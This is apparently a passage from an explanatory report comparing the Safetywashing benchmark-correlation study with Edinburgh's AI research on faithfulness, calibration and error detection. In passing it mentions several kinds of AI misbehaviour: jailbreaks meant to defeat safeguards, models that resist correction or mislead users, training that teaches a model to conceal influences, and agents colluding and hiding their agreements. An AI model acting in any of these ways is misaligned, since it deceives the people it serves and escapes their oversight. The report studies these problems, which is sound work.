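| QuALITY | Answer questions about long passages | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 0.822 |
| ANLI | Judge inferences chosen to fool earlier models | 0.815 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Give responses that people prefer | 0.787 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resist prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −0.314 |
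| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

For comparison, the correlation between two ordinary capability tests averaged 0.675. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that developers could raise their scores on these benchmarks just by training a larger model. They also found that verbal arguments poorly predicted which benchmarks would correlate with capability.

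The choice of formula can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it gives itself a 70% chance of being right. The Brier score, a common measure of this, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome. For a simple right-or-wrong prediction, it splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \mathbb{E}\big[(a_c-c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[a_c(1-a_c)\big]$$

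Here *c* is the model's confidence and *a*_c is how often it is right at that confidence. Only the first part measures calibration. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is meant to be better. Across chat models, doing well on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, compared with 0.201 for a measure using only the first part.

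Ren and colleagues also accuse some researchers of describing ordinary capability work as safety work to attract grants, and some companies of doing so for publicity. They offer this as an explanation for safetywashing but don't measure how often it happens. Their data don't cover the Edinburgh grants.

### How far the objection reaches

*Safetywashing* is awkward to cite when defending alignment research against research on trustworthiness, because by its measure the standard benchmarks for alignment with human preferences are among those most closely tied to capability. Ren and colleagues even call alignment theory counterproductive as a guide to machine learning research, though they value speculation about possible failures, such as systems that resist correction. They left out transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks, so their correlations don't apply directly to Edinburgh's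 work on explanations.

A correlation across models also differs from the effect of a method on one model. Most of the School's experiments on language models compare the same model with and without a new technique. When SpARE makes Llama3-8B follow a document more often, the improvement can't come from a larger model. Ren and colleagues accept that this comparison helps, but they warn that researchers have often abandoned it once a benchmark became popular. They would also want to know whether the next generation of models will solve the problem without such techniques.

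Evidence suggests that some of the problems the School studies persist in larger or newer models. In Edinburgh's comparison of Llama-2 models, the larger one gained more than twice as much in factual accuracy as in faithfulness to a supplied text. Larger models were also more confident in the wrong version of programs with swapped names, and some newer models gave worse answers when they reasoned for longer. Other problems, such as simple invented details in summaries, are shrinking as models grow. The 2024 correlations came from models such as Llama 3 70B, so researchers would need to recalculate them for current models.

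The best argument for Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's broad definition of AI safety is that a problem can hurt people before more capable models solve it. If a hospital uses a summariser this year, a detector that catches its false statements makes patients safer, even if next year's model won't need the detector. This argument doesn't show that such a detector would help with a system that was trying to mislead its users.

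Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata's detector predicts errors from the question and the retrieved passages, so it would rate a deliberately false answer as reliable if the model had good passages. Ferreira and colleagues remove a hint and compare the answers, which can expose an influence that preference training has taught the model to conceal. Their method is much closer to the oversight that alignment researchers want, although the developer has to guess which hint to remove.

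Some of the alignment projects that the UK AI Security Institute funds also resemble the School's research. For example, LawZero's system is meant to track where web data came from and how far to trust it, and to make its reasoning easier for people to inspect. Edinburgh researchers have studied both problems, the first in language models that read conflicting documents and the second in models that explain their answers. LawZero also wants to make its system less likely to pursue goals of its own, which better handling of documents would not do.

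Collusion between agents has a stronger claim to be a distinct safety problem, because more capable agents might find profitable agreements sooner and hide them better. Each agent could also follow its owner's instructions perfectly while the group harmed everyone else, so a developer who tested the agents one at a time would find nothing wrong.
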